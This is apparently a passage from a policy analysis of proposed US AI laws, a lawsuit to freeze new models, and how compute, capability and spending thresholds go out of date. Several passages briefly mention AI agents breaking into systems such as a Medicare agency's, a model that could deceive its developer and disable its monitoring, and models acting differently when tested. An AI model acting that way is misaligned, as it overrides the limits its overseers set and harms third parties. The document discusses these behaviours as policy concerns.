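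The Trump administration has acted without waiting for Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement in effect formalises what the administration already does. The White House's AI task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A president can start such a policy much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can end it just as quickly.

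### What the federal bills would do for people harmed today

The girl would benefit only if the new regulator tested models for encouraging self-harm. Release approval could include such tests, but the sponsors are mostly concerned with other risks. When they published an outline in November, Jacobs spoke of threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Approval of new models would also leave the chatbot the girl had been using in service, unless the government used its power against existing models.

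How a law defines danger could determine whether it addresses the present harms of chatbots. Anthropic's draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A chatbot that seriously injured 40 teenagers would fall short of the injury threshold, so a regulator using it would have no reason to run tests that might have prevented those injuries.

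None of the three bills would do much for the man who lost his housing benefit, because the software that rejected him is probably not a frontier model and the mistake was in one agency's use of it. The bills would do more in the case of the man with the weapon design. Tests before release could find that a model gives expert help with pathogens, and all three bills would let the government block that model. This would protect people now as well as later if models in use or about to be released can already give such help.

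The only liability rule that Hashim and colleagues describe is in the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Medicare agent's case seems to fit the rule almost exactly, since OpenAI had not asked the agent to break into anything and the agency was not a customer. The girl's case fits less well because she was using the chatbot herself, so a lawyer for the company would argue that she was not a third party. The weapon design would probably fall outside the rule, because the model did what its user asked.

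The rule would also give developers a stronger reason to watch their agents. A victim would presumably not have to show which safeguard the developer should have used, which is hard for an outsider to do. But a developer can pay only so much, so the rule complements the power to block a model and could not replace it.

### What the bills would cost if AI progress is slow

The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three bills to the frontier licence in the earlier worked example, which had a negative value if AI progress was slow. If approval took three months, every improved model would reach hospitals and schools three months later, including any that was better at helping suicidal users. Established companies could absorb the delay more easily than new competitors could.

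The FRONTIER Act would probably cost less because it is the least prescriptive of the three. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the version introduced in July tied its duties to large investments in AI research so that smaller companies would be exempt. But the act does less if progress is fast. A government that can block a model but has no binding standard must decide what is too dangerous when the model is already built and its developer is impatient to release it.

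The SAFE AI Act looks the most expensive at first because it would put evaluators in every large developer and set federal standards for models. Some of that spending would remain worthwhile, because trained evaluators are useful however fast AI advances.

Its most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what goes into developing a model. The center could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. People who fear loss of control want this power because an AI system that improves its successors without supervision could change faster than anyone could test it.

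Unlike a licence, a limit on how fast AI capabilities may grow restricts developers only when progress is fast. Suppose the government could measure capabilities reliably and allowed them to rise by 50 percent a year. If they were rising by only 20 percent, the limit would delay nobody and would add little more than paperwork. If they were rising by 300 percent, it would slow development sharply. The limit is therefore most restrictive in the future where its supporters think it is necessary. For a policymaker trying to minimise regret, that makes it more attractive than a rule that delays every release regardless of the pace of progress.

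Limits on inputs could hold developers back even if progress were slow. A cap on computing power would do this if developers needed more computation each year just to keep improving a little. A ban on fully automated research might also do so, because a struggling field could depend on automation to keep advancing. A limit on capability itself would avoid this problem but be harder to enforce, because nobody yet has a measure of capability that companies could not game.

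None of these limits would help the girl or the man who lost his benefit, because slowing AI's improvement does not repair a harmful system already in use. The limits might give schools, employers and courts more time to adjust to new systems.

The SAFE AI Act's schedule is awkward for people who expect fast progress. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Anyone who expects human-level AI by then would have to rely on the emergency powers, and the secretary would need to learn of a danger without the evaluators who are supposed to find it. People who expect slower progress could reasonably welcome the time to hire those evaluators.

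The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties, though its only Republican supporter is Maloy, who liked that it "brings in an outside set of eyes" and leaves room for Utah's own safeguards. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. The obvious demands from opponents would be to remove its limits on growth and its liability rule.

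### The suit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

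The groups allege that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. They cite cyberattacks by AI agents and the companies' statements that AI might one day destroy humanity. Those statements would weaken a claim that the companies had misled the public about the risk of catastrophe, but in this case they are evidence that the companies knew of the danger and carried on.

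The groups also say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat. This matters because a private plaintiff under that law generally has to show a loss of its own. Under the law, courts can mainly order a business to stop unlawful conduct and return money it wrongly took. They can't award ordinary damages, so the girl's family would receive nothing for her injury even if the groups won completely.

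When the Associated Press reported the filing, the companies had not responded to requests for comment and no judge had considered the claims. The groups face a difficult task because judges usually fit an order to the harm a plaintiff has proved, and a halt to all new models from five companies would go far beyond the documented break-ins. A narrower order, such as a ban on giving agents internet access until the companies can contain them, would be easier to connect to that evidence and would have directly addressed the Medicare break-in.

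Anyone concerned mainly with present harm has a reason to hesitate over the broader request, because a ban on new models would leave today's chatbots in service and stop companies from replacing them with safer ones. The British institute's replay of its July incident suggested that newer models can be safer, at least under test conditions. If slow progress made the feared catastrophe unlikely, the ban would have large drawbacks and very little benefit. Someone who expects loss of control within a few years could accept those drawbacks, as the plaintiffs evidently do.

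Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline, although the coalition includes Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI had both signed a September letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that asked the Senate for binding standards and independent evaluations, and two months later they were asking for a halt. Suing five of the world's richest companies takes far more money and staff than signing a letter, so these groups were willing to spend their own resources on a shared cause.

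Others also combine concerns about present harms and advanced AI. Gold (2026), in *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*, lists a youth group's main goals as preventing catastrophic risk, letting states pass their own laws, protecting people against digital fakes, and designing products that protect their users. This is good evidence that campaigners don't have to choose one concern. It provides little evidence on whether any single measure addresses both, and a halt to new models mostly addresses one.

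The plaintiffs have also put off the hard question of what would end a halt if a judge ordered one. A child-safety group might be satisfied once the companies showed that their chatbots no longer encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves. A group worried about loss of control would probably want proof that developers could contain their most capable agents, which could take many years longer.

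## How a rule written now can stay useful as AI changes

Legislators writing almost any AI law must define systems that nobody has built yet. A few years later, those definitions may cover dozens of harmless products or miss the most dangerous one. The lawsuit in San Francisco raises a similar problem. The groups suing want a judge to stop five companies from developing new AI models, so someone would have to decide what counts as new.

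### The Collingridge dilemma and lock-in

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects and hardest to change once people know them.

Suppose a hospital starts using an AI agent to write patients' notes. In the first month, the hospital could easily cancel the contract or require nurses to keep writing some notes themselves. But nobody knows yet whether nurses who stop writing notes get worse at noticing that a patient is deteriorating. Ten years later researchers may know, but by then the hospital will have trained hundreds of nurses to work with the agent and stored its records in the supplier's format.

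The hospital's problem is lock-in, meaning an early choice has become hard to reverse because people and later decisions depend on it. Rules can lock in too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work. Even early decisions about how to apply SB 53, such as how to sort incident reports, will affect how California manages AI risks for years.

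Lock-in can be useful. Once Illinois has several years of audit reports and auditors who know how to examine a frontier developer, a later legislature can give the auditors more to do. A modest law can also set a precedent for a stronger one. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown, set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. SB 53 had evidently not closed off stronger rules, although the AI break-ins of that summer probably did more to change the governor's position than anything the law had produced.

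Early rules do harm when they make a bad definition hard to change or give some groups a reason to keep it. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a safety incident, so removing its condition that someone be hurt now takes three bills. Companies that have organised their compliance work around a definition will want to keep it, and the auditors who sell checks against it may too. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft federal bill would use up Congress's current willingness to act and prevent stronger regulation. Congress could amend a weak law, but its members might think they had already dealt with the subject.

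Rules take time to become entrenched. Colorado replaced its AI Act before the main duties had begun, and before any agency had built a programme around them or any job applicant had used them.

### Why lawmakers chose computing power

Compute thresholds are the clearest example of a definition that can go out of date. The threshold is 10^26 computing operations in California's SB 53 and 10^25 in the EU AI Act. SB 53 also covers a developer that has only begun to train a model above its threshold, according to National Law Review.

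Engineers commonly estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Doubling both figures gives 2.4 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds. SB 53 also counts any later training toward the total.

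SB 53's review clause helps explain why compute was attractive. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, anyone recommending a new definition must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two because developers have to plan training runs months ahead and the result is a single number. Outsiders can roughly estimate it from the chips and time involved. A high threshold also spares small companies, because few can afford so much computation.

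### How a compute threshold ages

When SB 53 passed, Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that cheaper computing and continued investment could bring more and more developers over the law's threshold, which would have made its scope too broad.

The opposite problem appeared just over a year later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though compute remains very important for research. The disclosure also weakens the case that outsiders can verify compute, because public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. A regulator relying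 on those estimates would have thought the law covered models that it did not cover.

It's unclear how many of Anthropic's most capable models fall below the threshold. In the forum discussion that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one participant pointed out that Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest lines, could be above it even if "most" models are below. According to the same discussion, an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The models therefore don't fall below 10^26 merely because Anthropic left out that stage.

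If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is still a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires reports on new models and incidents only for models that meet its definition of a frontier model. One of the best models of 2026 could therefore deceive its developer and disable its monitoring without anyone having to tell the state. Anthropic voluntarily publishes a lot about its models, so the public may not have lost much information yet, but the company could stop.

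The European threshold of 10^25 operations gives regulators more time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, and would drop below the threshold soon after. If the computation halved each year instead, the drop would take a little over three years. The European Commission can also bring a model below the threshold under the same rules if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

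Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would help for a while, but as computing gets cheaper, it would also cover more companies, some with models well behind the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models from the best developers while covering much weaker models from others.

### Thresholds based on capability, spending or use

| Basis of the threshold | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
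|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Roughly | Better methods let capable models fall below it |
| Tested capability | No | Only with access to the model | Tests go out of date, and models may act differently when tested |
| Revenue or spending | Usually | Often, from company accounts | Misses a dangerous model from a small company |
| Use | Partly | Often | Misses models that only the developer's staff use |

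A capability threshold comes closest to measuring the danger itself. A law that covers any model that can help a novice make a pathogen applies no matter how efficiently the developer trained the model. But the developer can't know whether the law applies until someone tests the model. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Sarma and colleagues describe MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, on which GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, close to human experts, and since then so many models have scored in the high eighties that the exam hardly distinguishes between them.

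OpenAI has proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that falls between compute and capability. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token in a text, before the later stages of training. Companies often express it as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of about 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, considers pretraining loss "directionally much better than just compute" because so much progress comes from using compute more efficiently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

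Kaplan is more doubtful about setting a legal or voluntary limit on loss. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which gives models many of their most useful abilities, and developers could game the measure. A limit would also encourage them to do more of their training through reinforcement learning.

Several state proposals have based coverage on spending. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in a year and have trained a model with over 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Combining the two tests lets the bill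 use a lower compute threshold without covering small companies. Better algorithms also do little to take a company out of coverage if it spends the savings on more research.

The drawback is that a company's size is a poor guide to the risk of any particular model. A rule based on size could cover a rich developer's harmless spelling checker but miss a small firm that could do great damage with a copy of a stolen model. The Reason Foundation also worries that companies will face a different definition in each state, and would prefer a common one based on national and international standards.

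Thresholds based on use work best for present harms. The EU's rules for software that decides on public benefits depend on what is being decided, so they can protect someone who loses housing benefit whether the agency used a list of rules or a frontier model. They will probably stay useful for a long time, because people will still need housing after today's computing thresholds are outdated. But a rule that applies only once a product has a million users won't cover an agent used only inside a laboratory.

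For advanced-AI risk, it makes sense to use spending or compute to decide which developers must be tested, and the test results to decide what else they must do. A harmless developer selected by mistake would then have to pay for a test, but not meet the law's other duties.

### Delegated powers, reviews, expiry dates and if-then commitments

Legislators can keep a threshold current by delegating the power to change it. They set the rule's purpose and limits and let an official fill in or update specified parts. The official usually publishes a proposal, takes comments and then adopts a final version that has the force of law. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer this way (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), but the legislature removed that power.

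The European Commission can amend the compute threshold by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months. This is much faster than passing a new law, and elected politicians can still stop it. In the United States, companies can challenge an agency's rule in court, and since 2024 federal judges have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress would therefore have to state plainly which definitions the agency may change.

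California relies on a scheduled review instead. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the Department of Technology to assess recent developments by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend changes to the definitions. Only the legislature can adopt those changes. The dates below show how long it could take California to respond to Kaplan's disclosure. The last two dates assume an ordinary bill that passes near the end of the 2027 session.

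| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Deadline for public comments to the department |
| 4 December 2026 | Kaplan discloses the compute figures |
| 1 January 2027 | Deadline for the department's first assessment |
| September 2027 | Legislature passes a new definition |
| January 2028 | The new definition takes effect |

The department says on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page that it will consider only comments sent through its form before June. The most important fact about the threshold came out six months after that deadline, too late for the public to raise it in their comments.

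Staff at the California Department of Technology can still consider it, because the law requires them to assess recent evidence, but they would have only four weeks. The legislature could also act faster by passing an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds majority.

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a provision on a set day unless the legislature renews it. Opponents of a bad rule then don't have to find a majority to repeal it, because it lapses unless its supporters find a majority to keep it. The federal draft that Roll Call reported in June 2026 would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, after which states could have enforced them again. AI can change a lot in three years, though, and states would have been unable to respond in the meantime.

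Expiry dates suit restrictions that depend on a forecast, such as a cap on training, but work less well for institutions. A good engineer may not join a testing team that could close in two years, and a company can delay cooperating with the team until the law expires.

If-then commitments are duties that take effect when a model gets a specified test result. For example, a law might require that if a model helps people without training in biology complete a key step in making a pathogen, its developer must protect the weights against theft and may not release the model until independent testers have found its safeguards effective. The law could pass now but would have no effect until a model reaches that level. To be enforceable, it has to specify the test, who runs it, which result triggers the duty, and what would end the restriction.

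Kaplan describes OpenAI's recent proposal in similar terms. The laboratories would share a series of limits, defined partly by loss, and each would promise to stay below the next limit until its methods for understanding and monitoring AI were good enough. Such a promise is easier to change than a law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 critics accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

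### RAND's advice on triggers

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues sorts policies by how much they depend on a timeline and advises governments to match each policy to the evidence that matters for it. Security rules should respond to what models have been shown to do. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it, so governments need access to models before release and staff who can test them. Sarma and colleagues add that officials should consider practical obstacles, since a new capability doesn't always give attackers an advantage over defenders.

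Governments can base economic adjustment policies on effects they can measure, such as lost jobs, falling wages and changes in productivity. If the disruption takes years, they will have time to act. But if AI replaced a large share of office workers within months, retraining might not help, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

Much the same reasoning applies to chatbot safety. A regulator can use records of injured teenagers to work out what to change before more users get hurt, but the first injuries from an engineered pathogen might be the beginning of the disaster.

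Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete signs that should make governments reassess their plans. One is an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against treating such signs as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate. They also point out that policy did not change dramatically after AI passed professional exams or outgrew benchmarks meant to last for years.

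That history can also support pre-commitment. No law attached a duty to those milestones, so we can't tell whether an automatic response would have worked. Without one, people who want to continue development can describe each new ability as less impressive than it looked. Legislators may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know which company it will stop. Someone who thinks a capability will never arrive gives up little beyond the cost of testing by agreeing to restrict it.

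The strongest reason for caution is that tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, and the test flags the one dangerous model along with five safe ones. If each flag automatically delays release by a month, at $20 million per model, the five false alarms cost $100 million. If each flag automatically bans the model, at $2 billion per model, they cost $10 billion. Both rules protect the public equally if experts use the month to identify the dangerous model and ban it.

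An automatic response therefore makes most sense when it is temporary and fairly inexpensive. The law could require a developer whose model gets a certain test result to notify the regulator, admit evaluators and hold the model back for a month. People would still decide on anything more drastic. The law would also need to specify whether the model stays on hold if they don't decide in time, and companies and safety groups would fight hard over that provision.

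### Flexible rules can also become weaker

An official who can lower a threshold can usually raise it too. A commerce secretary who disliked regulation could exempt most developers without asking Congress, and far fewer people would notice a technical rule than a vote to repeal the law. California avoids this danger because no official can change the definitions alone, but this also means that any update has to wait for the legislature.

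Legislators can make it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen it. For example, they could let an agency lower a compute threshold on its own but require a vote to raise it. A mistaken reduction would then be hard to undo, so cautious officials might avoid lowering the threshold at all. To reduce this problem, the agency's lower threshold could take effect quickly but expire after two years unless the legislature confirmed it.

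None of these tools helps if AI changes faster than the people using them can adapt, and Sarma and colleagues concede that it might. Hashim and colleagues reported in November 2026 that some people expected AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as summer 2027. They thought Congress could still act in time but that the states were more likely to, and noted that California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to work on the November recommendations from January.

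The draft SAFE AI Act is a good test of whether a federal law could keep up with AI. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, more than a year after the summer that worries some of these forecasters. The delay could also make a definition obsolete before anyone used it. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, after 18 months it would be about a fifth of what it was. A compute threshold fixed on the day of passage would then be about five times too high when the duties began.

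To start sooner, a rule has to rely on information that already exists. SB 27 would begin on 1 April 2027, which is feasible partly because measuring spending and compute doesn't require a new test. The bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development.

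Congress could use both approaches. The SAFE AI Act could immediately apply a few duties to companies above a spending threshold, such as reporting break-ins and giving existing government testers access to new models. Those duties would last until the commerce secretary adopted standards based on capability. If Congress instead ended the duties after 18 months and the standards were late, developers would be subject to neither until the standards were adopted.
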